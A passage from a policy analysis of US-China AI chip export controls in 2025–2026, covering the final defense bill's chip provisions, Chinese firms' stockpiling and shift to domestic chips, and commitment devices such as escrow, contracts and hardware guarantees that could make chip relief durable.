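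Another clause restricts any data center chip that first went on sale after January 1, 2026, and scores 4,800 or more. Nvidia could sell China the H200 but not a new chip with a third of the H200's processing power. This would stop Nvidia from designing a stronger chip for the Chinese market, as it designed the H20 and its predecessors, but the chips BIS may license would also grow older. Relief that Beijing valued in 2027 could be worth little by 2030, even if Washington kept its promises. BIS could revise the thresholds starting two years after it submitted the strategy, but only with the approval of a committee of several departments and after consulting Congress.

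### What survived into the final text

Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, report that the defense bill's final text gives Congress power over advanced chip exports. Chris McGuire, who worked on President Biden's National Security Council, told them it would ban Blackwell exports to China for the next 18 months. The Russian state news agency RIA Novosti, in *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026), quotes a provision limiting total shipments of licensed chips to China and Macau to half of shipments to customers in the United States. This is the volume condition from the January rule.

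| Clause | House bill, December 2025 | Senate bill, April 2026 | Final House text, as first reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice before each license | 30 days | 30 days, or 60 in summer | A role for Congress; details not reported |
| Joint resolution to block a sale | Yes, with fast-track procedures | No | Not reported |
| Existing licenses | Canceled | Canceled | Not reported |
| Temporary denial of all licenses | Until 14 days after a strategy | Until 14 days after a strategy | Not reported |
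| Strongest chips | No separate ban | Denied, with no end date | Denied for at least 18 months |
| Cap on shipments to China | None | None | Half of US shipments |
| Presidential waiver | None | None | None reported |

A cap on shipments would make little sense if Congress wanted to stop them all, so H200 sales would probably remain possible, at least after any temporary denial. Canceling the old licenses would also do less harm than it would have in the summer, because Nvidia has stopped shipping. But it could still affect the H200s waiting in Hong Kong. Both original bills cover transfers within China, including Hong Kong, so the companies holding those chips might need a new American license to transfer them to a mainland buyer.

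The Business Times says the ban would last "at least" 18 months. That could mean that it expires after 18 months, or that it continues until BIS changes the definition of a banned chip, as under the SAFE Chips Act of 2025. If it expires and Trump signs the bill in late December, he could license Blackwells again from about June 2028, seven months before he leaves office. If it does not expire, a president would have to act to end it and might need other departments to agree.

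Congress can write much longer bans. The same bill would keep Chinese vehicles out of the American market until at least 2042.

### The two companion bills

The final text also includes the MATCH Act and the Chip Security Act, which is meant to stop smuggling by making companies track their chips. An amendment that the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) received in June would have set requirements for security mechanisms on exported chips within a year and called for recommendations on whether chips with these mechanisms could go to more countries. That is a rare case of Congress linking better verification to looser controls. But Chinese regulators had already cited American proposals to track chips when they questioned the safety of the H20, so the mechanisms could make Beijing less willing to buy.

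The MATCH Act would push allies to stop selling China additional kinds of chipmaking equipment. McGuire said that negotiators had softened the bill but that it would still ban the use of American technology in exports of several advanced tools that China can buy today. The act would raise L, Beijing's loss from a later cutoff, by making it harder for Chinese factories to replace the missing American chips. It would also rule out relief on these tools, which would have strengthened China's own industry, as would the high-bandwidth memory Beijing reportedly asked for in 2025.

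### How the bills got this far

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the AI OVERWATCH Act in January 2026, about a week after BIS published its H200 rule. According to w.media's *The House Foreign Affairs Committee advances the AI Overwatch Act* (2026), the committee presented it partly as a way to write the Commerce Department's security conditions into law. Supporters used the same argument all year. In July, Senator Jim Banks' office announced in *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) that the act "codifies President Trump's restrictions." The argument let Republicans vote to limit the president's freedom while claiming to support his policy.

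The House Armed Services Committee approved its version of the defense bill by 44 votes to 12 on June 4, MeriTalk reported, though that vote was on the whole bill. In mid-July, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026) reported that all three chip bills would go into a package of amendments to the Senate's version, and that the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved versions of all three with significant bipartisan support. Beijing called the measures a threat to global supply chains (Chow (2026), in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). When Xi came to Washington in September, Schumer, Warren and Senator Andy Kim held a news conference to pressure Trump over the meeting, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

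Tiahrt (2026), in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, opposed including chip limits in the bill, arguing in November that Congress should leave out measures that would harm the American AI chip industry. Nvidia had won that argument a year earlier with help from the White House, but its position was now much weaker.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had resigned in November over allegations about his relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought Nvidia's chips. US officials allege that she worked for Chinese intelligence, which China denies. Prosecutors are examining whether Megaspeed helped to smuggle chips into China, and the company denies wrongdoing. Nvidia then rehired Jensen Huang. In early December he acknowledged to Congress that he had a relationship with Alice Huang but denied sharing sensitive information.

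Tim Scott, the Republican who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, approved adding the three bills to the final defense text on December 3. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes him as the last lawmaker whose agreement the sponsors needed. The Business Times says criticism of Huang won over lawmakers, but the bills had been in the Senate package since July, months before Huang resigned. The affair probably decided whether they would survive the last round of negotiations, where the GAIN AI Act had failed. Congress could therefore break a US promise to Beijing because of a scandal unrelated to China's conduct under the deal.

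The bills will also be hard to wait out because Democrats won both chambers in the November midterm elections and take control in January. Under the AI OVERWATCH Act, BIS would send its notices to the House Foreign Affairs and Senate Banking committees. The senior Democrats on those committees, Meeks and Warren, would normally become their chairs, and both sponsored bills in 2025 to restrict chip sales to China.

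Trump could veto the defense bill, but that would block much more than the chip measures. The bill authorizes $1.15 trillion and meets his request for defense spending, although it leaves out another $350 billion the White House wanted (Carter (2026), in *What’s in the $1.15 trillion National Defense Authorization Act?*). It also contains the yearly bills for the State Department and the intelligence agencies, a water projects bill and a forestry bill (U.S. House of Representatives (2026), in *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*). The Business Times expected Congress to pass the package within days.

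### The rule on rented chips

While Congress was negotiating, BIS restricted remote access to chips, the main alternative to buying them. Under its November rule, any data center needs a license to provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million points, and chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also require a license.

Suppose a Malaysian cloud company owns 2,000 H200s. If it rents 700 of them to ByteDance, it provides about 11.1 million points and stays under the limit. If it rents out 1,000, it provides 15.8 million and needs a license. With B200s, it would reach the limit at about 333 chips. Even below the limit, it needs a license to bring more chips into Malaysia.

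China threatened countermeasures but did not seem eager to carry them out. Eight days after BIS released the rule, China extended a pause on some of its own export controls. The more serious test comes in early 2027. The pause on China's mineral controls ends in January, and the grace period for existing data centers runs out around mid-February.

In 2025, Beijing negotiated an end to the restrictions on design software, but it may be unable to do the same with the rule on remote access. McGuire said that the final defense text would make the Commerce Department require licenses for such access. If so, a president could still negotiate over how generously BIS grants those licenses, but he could no longer agree to drop the requirement.

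Chinese retaliation may also deter Congress less than it deters a president. Trump suspended the affiliates rule because his administration would have taken the blame for idle car factories. A member of Congress who casts one of several hundred votes for a defense bill takes much less blame. In the earlier condition for keeping a promise, a + r ≥ b, the harm from retaliation, r, may be large for the president and small for the members of Congress who can overrule him.

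### Would a legal limit make a later promise more believable?

The bill would seem to make any presidential promise less credible. A president without the power to license Blackwells could only promise to persuade Congress, as Nixon did in 1972. If the final text still cancels existing licenses, Beijing would also see Congress end relief that a president had granted less than a year earlier, without accusing the buyers of anything.

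But a limit written into law might make an exception more believable if Congress later approved one. Suppose half of the deals a president might propose are solid, with a 90% chance of surviving each year, and half are shaky, with a 50% chance. Beijing can't tell them apart. If the president can grant relief alone, Beijing should expect a deal to have, on average, a 70% chance of surviving the year. That is below the 75% break-even point in the earlier example, so Beijing would turn down every deal.

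Now suppose each deal needs an act of Congress, and Congress approves 80% of the solid deals and 20% of the shaky ones. Out of 100 proposals it approves 40 solid deals and 10 shaky ones. The chance that an approved deal survives the year is

0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 50% = 82%,

which is enough for Beijing to accept. Congress rejects half of the proposals, but without the legal limit Beijing would have rejected all of them.

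This depends on Congress being able to tell a solid deal from a shaky one. If it approved both kinds equally often, Beijing would learn nothing from its approval, and the average would stay at 70%. Members voting on a 4,000-page defense bill may not be judging a chip deal at all, so a separate vote would be stronger evidence. Congress would also need to act while the chips are still worth having.

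The wording of the exception would matter just as much. If it only lifted the ban, Beijing would know that a majority in Congress had once supported the deal, but BIS could still revoke the licenses the next day. Only a law ordering BIS to approve the sales would protect them from a later president.

The bill could help Beijing a little even without a deal, at least for chips below the ban's threshold. Congress has spent a year debating H200 sales, and the final text apparently limits them without forbidding them. A later president could still stop the sales, but would find it harder to argue that Congress had never accepted them.

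## 2022–2026: how Chinese AI firms prepared for the next change

While Congress was finishing the defense bill in early December 2026, China's largest internet companies were planning to rely less on Nvidia. *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that all three were moving part of their 2027 spending on Nvidia chips and computing services to Chinese alternatives. Tencent was considering moving as much as half.

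Chinese AI companies have had to guess Washington's next step since 2022. They stockpiled American chips, bought or designed Chinese ones to use alongside them, and rented chips abroad. These choices are fairly clear evidence that the companies expected new restrictions, but weaker evidence of how much they would trust a formal American promise, because they have never received one.

### Buying ahead of a ban

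After the October 2022 rule, Tencent placed the first orders for the H800, Nvidia's slowed-down chip for China. When Washington banned the H800 a year later, Bloomberg reported that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told analysts the company had "one of the largest inventories of AI chips in China." He said the stockpile was enough to develop Tencent's Hunyuan model for at least another couple of generations.

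Chinese companies also stockpiled the H20, on a larger scale. Analysts estimate that Nvidia shipped about 1 million H20s in 2024 for roughly $12 billion, and Advisor Perspectives (2025) suggests that some were already for stockpiles. Liu's *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion* reports that Chinese companies ordered at least $16 billion more in the first three months of 2025. According to Nikkei Asia's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips*, those three companies wanted around 1 million chips, about a year's supply, ideally by the end of May.

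Most of the H20s that Chinese companies had ordered never arrived. Nvidia sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter of the April ban. At the 2024 average price of $12,000, that is about 380,000 chips, or four and a half months' supply at the 2024 rate. The companies had guessed right about the ban but ordered too late to be fully protected from it.

Besides fearing a ban, companies wanted H20s to run DeepSeek's models, one of which had become very popular after its release in January 2025. Fortune (2025) attributes the rush to this demand. But Nikkei Asia's sources say that the three companies had begun preparing for a ban in 2024. A Chinese technology executive told Nikkei Asia that the ban was "widely anticipated across the industry," though he said so after the ban, when claiming foresight would have made the industry look good. DeepSeek's popularity probably explains much of the size of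 the orders, so the earlier preparations are better evidence of distrust.

It is unclear how long the stocks could last. In May 2025 the Financial Times reported in *Chinese tech groups prepare for AI future without Nvidia* that insiders expected them to sustain AI development until around early 2026. Lau said the same month that Tencent could train models for "a few more generations." Both estimates could be right, because a company can stretch its stock by training smaller models or using its chips for fewer things. Tencent gave priority to uses that earned money immediately, such as advertising, and then to training its language models. It rented fewer chips to cloud customers, according to KrASIA. By November 2025 it still had enough chips for its own needs, but Sun, writing for TMTPost, reports that Lau admitted the shortage was slowing its cloud growth.

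Chipmakers also stockpiled parts. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Huawei, Baidu and others were stockpiling Samsung's high-bandwidth memory, four months before Washington restricted its sale to China. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, later estimated that Huawei had about 13 million stacks of this memory, enough for about 1.6 million of its 910C chips at eight stacks each. Such a stock can sustain Chinese chip production only temporarily. A July 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence report named memory as the next bottleneck, according to *Chinese companies are ditching Nvidia’s advanced accelerators for domestic AI suppliers* (Gao, 2026).

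### When a second supplier is worth the cost

A company can't simply swap Nvidia's chips for Huawei's, because AI software usually relies on CUDA, Nvidia's framework for programming its chips. Engineers have to adapt training code to Huawei's framework, CANN, then debug it and tune it for speed, often with Huawei's help. One Chinese executive told the Financial Times that switching would disrupt AI development for about three months.

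Suppose that a ban would cost an unprepared company $300 million in lost work. If it already runs some of its models on Chinese chips, the ban costs only $50 million. Maintaining both systems costs an extra $60 million a year. If q is the chance of a ban in a given year, the second supplier is worth paying for when

q × (300 − 50) > 60, or q > 24%.

A company that puts the chance at 40% would expect to save $100 million a year, so it should pay. At 10%, it would expect to save only $25 million, so it should stay with Nvidia alone.

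By the same calculation, a company with these costs that pays for a second supplier presumably thinks the chance of a ban is above 24%. But if a local government covers $40 million of the extra cost, the threshold falls to 8%, and the same decision is much weaker evidence of what the company expects from Washington.

Baidu ordered 1,600 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips in 2023, when Nvidia still had about 90% of the Chinese market, according to The Jakarta Post (2023). But in spring 2025, Huawei's biggest customers were still state-owned companies and firms in sensitive industries such as defense and finance. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu were only beginning to test Chinese alternatives. Most companies planned to keep training models on their Nvidia chips and use Chinese chips for inference.

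### How much of the market Chinese chips have taken

The research firm IDC counts the AI chips that suppliers ship in China. This report takes IDC's 2025 figures from Khaleej Times' *Chinese chipmakers claim nearly half of of local market* (2026) and its 2026 figures from TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). T-Head belongs to Alibaba and Kunlunxin to Baidu, so both companies have a second supplier in-house.

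| Supplier | Share of chips shipped, 2025 | Share, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 55% | 34% |
| Huawei | 20% | 28% |
| T-Head | 7% | 7% |
| Cambricon | 3% | 5% |
| Kunlunxin | 3% | 4% |
| Hygon | 2% | 3% |

Chinese suppliers had a 41% share in 2025. The five in the table had 47% in the first half of 2026, and smaller ones would add to that. *AI芯片行业* (2026), from the Chinese financial news site 中金在线, puts the domestic share above 60%, which is plausible if AMD kept roughly the 4% it had in 2025.

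These shares overstate how far Chinese chips have replaced Nvidia's best ones, because IDC counts a weak chip the same as a strong one. They also combine training and inference, a distinction Li (2026) makes in the title *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*. Many of the 678,000 chips Nvidia shipped in China in the first half of 2026 were probably weaker models too, because they shipped before any licensed H200s arrived.

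Spending plans, like shipments, show a shift toward domestic chips. In a Bloomberg Intelligence survey, 60 executives at Chinese software, finance, manufacturing and retail companies expected to raise the domestic share of their AI chip budgets from 30% to 46% within a year. Most of these firms probably use AI models rather than train leading ones, so they can switch to domestic chips more easily than DeepSeek or Alibaba.

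DeepSeek's experience shows how uneven the progress has been. In August 2025 it released an upgrade of its V3 model to suit the next generation of Chinese chips (Ren, 2025, *China Gets Closer to Finding Its Own Nvidia*). The same month, the Financial Times reported that DeepSeek had tried to train a new model on Huawei's chips, run into persistent technical problems and gone back to Nvidia's for training, while still using Huawei's for inference.

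AI models can be trained on Chinese chips. Huawei's researchers reported in 2025 that they had trained Pangu Ultra MoE, a model with 718 billion parameters, on about 6,000 Ascend chips. But Huawei has its own chip engineers and a strong reason to show customers that its chips can train large models.

Inference has moved faster. Tencent said in November 2026 that Chinese chips could already run efficient models such as its Hy4 flash well (郑, 2026, *腾讯称资本开支2027年仍将处于峰值*). Its managers said the chips were producing far more output than they had imagined a year earlier.

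### Renting chips abroad

Chinese companies could also rent Nvidia chips abroad that they could not buy at home. The Irish Times' *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips* (2025), a Financial Times story, reports that Alibaba and ByteDance were training their latest language models in Southeast Asian data centers. Non-Chinese companies typically ran these data centers, according to IBTimes UK's *Alibaba and ByteDance Move AI Training To Southeast Asia*. DeepSeek was an exception and trained its model in China because it had a large stock of Nvidia chips from before the bans.

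Chinese tech companies' offshore training of AI models increased steadily after the H20 ban, according to people cited in OODAloop's *China’s tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*. One data center operator in Singapore called it "all legally compliant." BIS later cast doubt on that in its November 2026 rule on remote access, which made claims about the legal status of earlier arrangements. Morrison Foerster calls those claims significant but contestable. BIS also counts linked data centers together, so a company can't stay under the new limit by spreading its work across connected sites.

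Tencent ended some prepaid computing contracts after the rule came out, according to *小微日活3000万* (卫夕指北, 2026). *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) reports that Alibaba warned the rule could affect its plans for overseas data centers. Smaller developers seem to have suffered more. Z.AI fell behind schedule on its next main model, and Moonshot AI said that without overseas computing, the gap between its major releases could grow from six months to more than a year.

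Renting chips was a good hedge against a ban on shipments to China, but it offered little protection if Washington's general attitude changed, because the chips were still American and the US government could cut off rentals too. Chinese chips are less exposed to this risk, though their makers still depend partly on foreign memory and equipment.

### Distrust, demand and orders from Beijing

The companies' behavior in 2023 and early 2025 is the best evidence of what they expected from Washington. Tencent was stockpiling and Baidu was buying from Huawei while Nvidia's chips were better and still on sale. Even this evidence is imperfect, because Beijing was already trying to influence purchases. Bloomberg reported in September 2024 that regulators were informally discouraging companies from buying the H20. That pressure may explain some of the later interest in Huawei's chips, but it doesn't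 explain the rush for H20s a few months later, which went against the guidance.

Later figures reflect several causes. Many local governments built data centers in 2025 with implicit instructions to "buy Chinese," according to Khaleej Times. AP's *Nvidia loses its AI chip edge in China* (2026) recounts that Beijing had switched to encouraging domestic chips by the time Trump allowed H200 sales. A company that buys from Huawei may think another American ban is likely, or may just be doing what its government wants. Chinese chips have also improved, and some companies would buy them for inference even if they trusted Washington completely.

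Large purchases of American chips are just as ambiguous. Tencent's capital spending rose 527% in the third quarter of 2026, to 81.4 billion yuan (about $12 billion). That could look like another rush to buy before a cutoff, but Tencent attributed it to the cost of starting new AI businesses, and American technology companies, which had no export controls to fear, were also spending heavily.

Chinese AI companies correctly expected the H20 ban, but Washington had promised them nothing at the time. Their prediction is therefore evidence that new controls were likely without a deal, and a deal might make them less likely. The companies had reportedly ordered 2 million H200s by April 2026, which shows that they were willing to buy chips when controls were relaxed, perhaps partly because they expected the relief to end.

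### What the hedges do to the value of relief

Hedging reduces both the harm from a cutoff and the value of relief. In the earlier break-even condition, p ≥ L / (g + L), only the ratio of the loss L to the gain g matters. If hedges halve the gain from 4 to 2 and the loss from 12 to 6, Beijing still needs at least a 75% chance each year that the deal survives. Hedges make the deal easier to accept only if they reduce the loss by a larger percentage than the gain.

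A stockpile reduces the loss from a cutoff during the first months. It takes little away from the value of later deliveries, because chips wear out and newer models keep arriving. A second supplier can reduce the loss for longer. Suppose that keeping Chinese chips in use lowers Beijing's yearly gain (g) from 4 units to 3 but halves the loss from a cutoff (L) to 6. The break-even chance then falls to 67%. It returns to 75% if companies drop their Chinese suppliers once American chips are plentiful.

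For inference, Chinese firms' hedges have probably already removed much of what they would gain from relaxed controls and much of what they would lose if the controls returned. If Chinese chips can run Tencent's models well, Tencent gains less from buying Nvidia's and suffers less when they stop coming. For training, relief that supplies chips would still be worth a lot, and losing it would hurt. Lau said in November 2026 that Tencent's next model might take longer because it had less advanced computing power available abroad, even though he expected Chinese suppliers to catch up eventually. Moonshot's warning suggests that a cutoff could still double the time a developer needs for a new model.

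Beijing seems to want Chinese suppliers to keep most of the domestic market whatever Washington offers. Gao reports on a Chinese plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan ($294 billion) on data centers over five years, with domestic companies supplying at least 80% of core technologies such as chips. If officials apply the 80% minimum to chips alone, American suppliers could provide at most a fifth of the chips for these data centers, even if Washington lifted every restriction.

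## Ways to make chip relief last

Chinese companies have prepared for the next cutoff by stockpiling American chips and learning to use Chinese ones. Washington and Beijing could also build some protection into the deal with a commitment device. In the break-even condition, p ≥ L / (g + L), such a device can raise p, the chance that the relief survives another year, or reduce L, Beijing's loss if the relief ends.

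With a yearly gain of 4, cutting L from 12 to 4 lowers the survival chance Beijing needs from 75% (12/16) to 50% (4/8). L may be easier to change than p, because the two governments can start reducing L the day they sign, while future presidents and Congresses will largely decide p.

Nobody seems to have published a full set of ways to make relief last in a chips-for-limits deal, so how most of them would work for chips has to be inferred. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) comes closest. It asks how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. Patell and Guest warn that a state's incentives change as its power grows, and that its leaders change too, so a gesture today proves little about how the state will act later. Spending money to show goodwill is particularly weak evidence, because a government that planned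 to break its word would also spend it if it expected to gain enough later. They put more hope in costs that a government can recover by keeping its promise.

### Making the relief harder to end

A law ordering BIS to license stated quantities would raise p more than the other legal forms, because a president can end those without Congress. Votes from many members of both parties would raise it further, since neither party could then easily campaign against the deal as the other's mistake.

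That support does not currently exist. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued in May that Washington should reject any deal that eases chip controls in return for Chinese safety commitments. It noted that at the first official AI talks, in Geneva in 2024, the Americans brought technical experts, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want to keep export controls out of the talks entirely. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* rates Beijing's willingness to keep AI commitments as low and recommends tightening the controls while the talks go on. Compute limits that inspectors could check might at least partly address that concern about Beijing keeping its commitments.

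A treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate, which in practice would require votes from both parties. In *Giving the Treaty a Purpose*, a study of 7,966 American agreements from 1982 to 2012, Julian Nyarko attributes the longer life of treaties to the political difficulty of getting that consent, which shows that a president is serious about the promise. In a reply, Koremenos (2019) notes that Nyarko measures durability by how long an agreement stays on an official list of treaties in force. A chip treaty could stay on that list for years after BIS stopped granting licenses.

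The deal could also bar Washington from ending the relief without a year's notice and a stated finding that China had broken its limits. This would rule out a withdrawal like the one from the Iran deal. But the executive branch does not accept that Congress can impose such conditions on leaving a treaty. The Justice Department's *Congressionally Mandated Notice Period for Withdrawing from the Open Skies Treaty* (2020) concluded that a law requiring 120 days' notice was unconstitutional because it interfered with the president's exclusive authority to execute treaties and conduct diplomacy. In 2018, the department also advised that Trump could leave NAFTA, the North American trade agreement, without new legislation. According to Lawfare's *OLC Releases Opinions on the President’s Obligations Related to NAFTA*, the department noted that Congress had set no limits on withdrawal when it approved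 the agreement.

Congress would therefore do better to set the limits at the start and attach them to the licenses instead of the treaty. The Constitution gives Congress power over foreign commerce, so a law that kept chip licenses valid for a year after the president gave notice would probably have a stronger constitutional basis than one that restricted when he could give it.

Someone would still have to decide whether China had broken the limits. Avellar and Grunewald sort the available checks by whether they establish where chips are, who uses them or what they are used for. Findings about location would probably cause the fewest arguments, since a chip is either in the declared data center or not. The two governments could give the decision to a panel with a member from a third country.

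*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes a stronger arrangement, in which an international authority licenses chip exports to a shared list of countries. If the authority also licensed sales to China, BIS could no longer revoke permission for them by itself. But according to the paper, it is hard to design a system like this that survives one country's decision to break it.

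### Making a cutoff less damaging

Early delivery is the simplest way to reduce L. Suppose Washington promises 500,000 chips over five years. If they arrive evenly, a cutoff after the first year leaves China with 100,000, or 20% of what it expected. If 300,000 arrive in the first year, the same cutoff leaves China with 60%. The drawback for Beijing is that more of its chips will be old by the fifth year.

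Spare parts would keep those chips useful. If 5% of the chips in a 10,000-chip data center fail each year, a stock of 2,000 spares would last about four years. Iran kept its new airliners after 2018 but had few parts to maintain them. Beijing would also want the right to keep using the software the chips need, preferably with copies already in China.

Money held by a third party could cover some of the remaining loss. Patell and Guest describe a version in which the United States places assets in escrow, gets them back if it keeps its commitment and forfeits them if it doesn't. For chips, Washington could deposit money with a bank in a neutral country, and Beijing would collect it if Washington ended the relief without a finding of breach. If the payment were worth 6 to Beijing, L would fall from 12 to 6 and the break-even chance to 60%.

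The deposit would also give a president a reason to keep the promise. In the earlier example, new mines and magnet factories outside China reduced his total loss from breaking it to 4, less than the 5 he would gain. If forfeiting the deposit added even 2 to that loss, he would keep his word. But the forfeit might matter less to him if his predecessor had set the money aside, and cash would be a poor substitute for chips that Beijing could not buy from anyone else.

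Washington could also sell chips that China could replace more easily. Phillips-Robins and Tan propose matching the quality of exported chips to that of China's own and capping their number. They aim to preserve a fixed American lead, but the policy would also make a cutoff easier to survive, because Chinese companies could switch to domestic chips of similar quality. For the same reason, the relief would be worth less to China.

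### When Washington has had to pay for changing the law

A contract could require the US government to compensate a company if the government withdrew the relief. This has a good precedent in American banking.

In the early 1980s, hundreds of savings and loan associations, which took deposits and lent mainly for homes, were failing. The federal fund that insured their deposits could not afford to close them. In 1985 it had about $4.6 billion, while regulators estimated they needed $15.8 billion. So regulators persuaded healthy associations and outside investors to take over failing ones whose debts exceeded their assets. In return, they promised that a buyer could record the shortfall as an asset called goodwill and count it toward the capital the law required.

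In 1989 Congress stopped associations from counting this goodwill after a short transition, which left many with too little capital. Three sued, and by then regulators had seized two of them.

In *United States v. Winstar Corp.* (1996), the Supreme Court ruled 7–2 that the government had to pay damages. Justice David Souter, writing for four justices, explained that the contracts left Congress free to change the law but made the government liable for the resulting losses. He conceded that such agreements could discourage regulation by making it more expensive, which would be their purpose in a chip deal.

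A chip contract could work the same way. Washington could still revoke Nvidia's licenses, but it would owe a stated sum if it did so while China was keeping to its limits. Nvidia would then pass some of the money on to its Chinese customers.

The license alone would not provide this protection. In May 1994 President Clinton banned imports of Chinese arms, and officials revoked permits that American dealers already held. The Federal Circuit, in *B-West Imports, Inc. v. United States* (1996), denied the dealers compensation because the rules had always allowed revocation. Only Congress provided relief, by letting in shipments that had already left China or reached an American port.

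An official's reassurance doesn't help either. In March 1989 the government told the dealer Mitchell Arms that it could rely on its rifle permits, and the company confirmed an order. Within about a week of announcing a freeze on new applications, the government suspended existing permits too. It later revoked them, and Mitchell Arms lost its claim over the revocation. In *Mitchell Arms, Inc. v. United States* (1993), the Federal Circuit compared the case with that of a company that had spent more than $200 million on a plutonium recycling plant with the government's encouragement, was then refused an operating permit, and received no compensation.

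BIS would also need legal authority to make the contract. The deposit insurance fund had explicit power to guarantee buyers against loss, but BIS does not appear to have a similar power. Federal law generally forbids agencies from promising money that Congress has not provided, so Congress would have to approve an open-ended guarantee.

Even with a valid contract, the government can sometimes avoid paying when a "public and general" act incidentally interferes with the contract. In *Winstar*, Souter rejected that defense partly because the 1989 law had largely released the government from its own promises, but only two other justices joined him on this point. The government would have a better argument if it adopted a worldwide rule on advanced chips than if it targeted Nvidia's Chinese sales. The contract should therefore say that the government must pay even if the change in law is general.

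The promise to pay should also be in a contract that doesn't depend on a treaty. Under the U.S. Code's *Pendency of claims in other courts* and the sections printed with it, the court that hears most large contract claims against the government cannot hear claims that arise from a treaty unless Congress makes an exception.

Damages can also come late and be small. Seven years passed between the 1989 law and the *Winstar* ruling. In a later case from the same crisis, the Federal Circuit agreed that Congress had broken a promise by taking back benefits, but it limited the damages to what the original contract provided. An amount fixed in advance and already in escrow would avoid much of this.

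### Retaliation and false alarms

Some devices don't depend on American courts. For example, China's compute limits could lapse if the relief ended. This would reduce L only a little, because Beijing would regain its freedom to build but not the time it had lost. It would mainly raise r, what Washington would lose from retaliation, and only if Washington valued the limits, which a president who thought China was ignoring them would not.

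Beijing could also threaten to withhold supplies that Washington needs, as it did with rare earths to win the trade truce. According to the White House, China agreed in September to import at least 10 million metric tons of American coal in 2027 and 2028 (Wu 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). Canceling some of those purchases would be milder than cutting off magnets, and so a more believable response if Washington merely delayed some licenses.

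Onni Aarne and James Petrie describe a much stronger form of retaliation in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025). Two groups of countries could each disable much of the other's AI computing power by refusing to renew the chips' operating licenses. They expect governments to use this mainly as leverage, not to switch chips off regularly. Congress seems very unlikely to give Beijing that power over American data centers.

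A false accusation can do more damage when retaliation is more automatic. Suppose inspectors check China's computing power every month, and each check has a 2% chance of wrongly finding a violation. If one bad result ends the deal, the deal has about a 78% chance of surviving a year (0.98¹²) even when China obeys every limit. If ending the deal takes two bad results in a row, and the errors are independent, that chance rises above 99%. The improvement would be smaller in practice, because a faulty method can produce the same error twice. Waiting for a second result would also give a real violator an extra month.

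Some false accusations would be deliberate. A finding of breach would return Washington's deposit and let it end the relief, so a president who wanted to leave the deal would have a reason to seek such a finding. Beijing would have a similar temptation if its limits lapsed whenever chips failed to arrive, because it could hold chips at customs, as it did with the H200s in Hong Kong, and then complain of a shortage. The deal should therefore count chips as delivered once they are ready for Chinese customs to clear.

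Small responses would make either kind of accusation less dangerous. If Washington withheld 10% of the chips due in a quarter, China could raise its ceiling slightly or slow some mineral licenses. The dispute could then continue for months without ending the deal.

### What reassures Beijing worries Washington

Chips that Washington can't take back protect China if the US breaks its promise, but they also leave Washington with less to withhold if China breaks its own.

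| Form of relief | If Washington breaks the deal | If Beijing breaks the deal |
|---|---|---|
| Chips delivered to China | China keeps using them, with fewer repairs | Washington can only stop further deliveries |
| Memory or chipmaking equipment | China keeps the chips and skills it has gained | Washington has strengthened Huawei's supply |
| Computing rented abroad | China can lose access within days | Washington can cut access within days |
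| Chips with a remote-disable function | China can lose chips inside its own data centers | Washington can switch them off |

FDD, a hawkish think tank, objected to the H200 sales in December 2025, arguing that they would let Chinese firms buy superior components immediately and set a bad precedent for later negotiations.

Washington has its own break-even condition. Suppose it gains 4 a year from China's limits and loses M if Beijing takes the chips and then ignores the limits. If early delivery simply moves the potential loss from one side to the other, the numbers might look like this:

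| Delivery schedule | L | Chance Beijing needs | M | Chance Washington needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late | 12 | 75% | 4 | 50% |
| Even | 8 | 67% | 8 | 67% |
| Early | 4 | 50% | 12 | 75% |

If Beijing thinks there is a 60% chance that Washington will keep its word, and Washington thinks there is an 80% chance that Beijing will, only early delivery satisfies both. If both estimates are 60%, no delivery schedule works, and the two sides need an arrangement that reduces one side's loss by more than it increases the other's.

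Chips could be designed so that neither government can disable them alone. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes attaching a secure processor to an AI chip to enforce rules on how people use it. Either the owner alone or a group of states could set those rules. If switching off a chip in China required the consent of Washington and two neutral governments, Washington could still respond to a proven violation but could not disable the chip simply because it had changed its mind.

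This technology is not ready. Patell and Guest cite an estimate that it could take several years to develop. According to the proposal, early versions may have to compromise on security. Beijing would also have to be convinced that the chip had no second, hidden switch. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia in 2025 over fears of such a switch.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* considers a different restriction, modifying chips so that they are useful only for running finished models. Washington would have less to fear from such chips if Beijing broke the deal. But Chinese chips already run finished models fairly well, so Beijing would gain much less from the modified chips than from chips that can train new models.

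### A sample package

The following package is an invention, though several of its parts come from published proposals.

- **Chips.** Congress orders BIS to license 400,000 H200s, or newer chips with the same total performance, over four years. Half arrive in the first year, with spare parts for four years.
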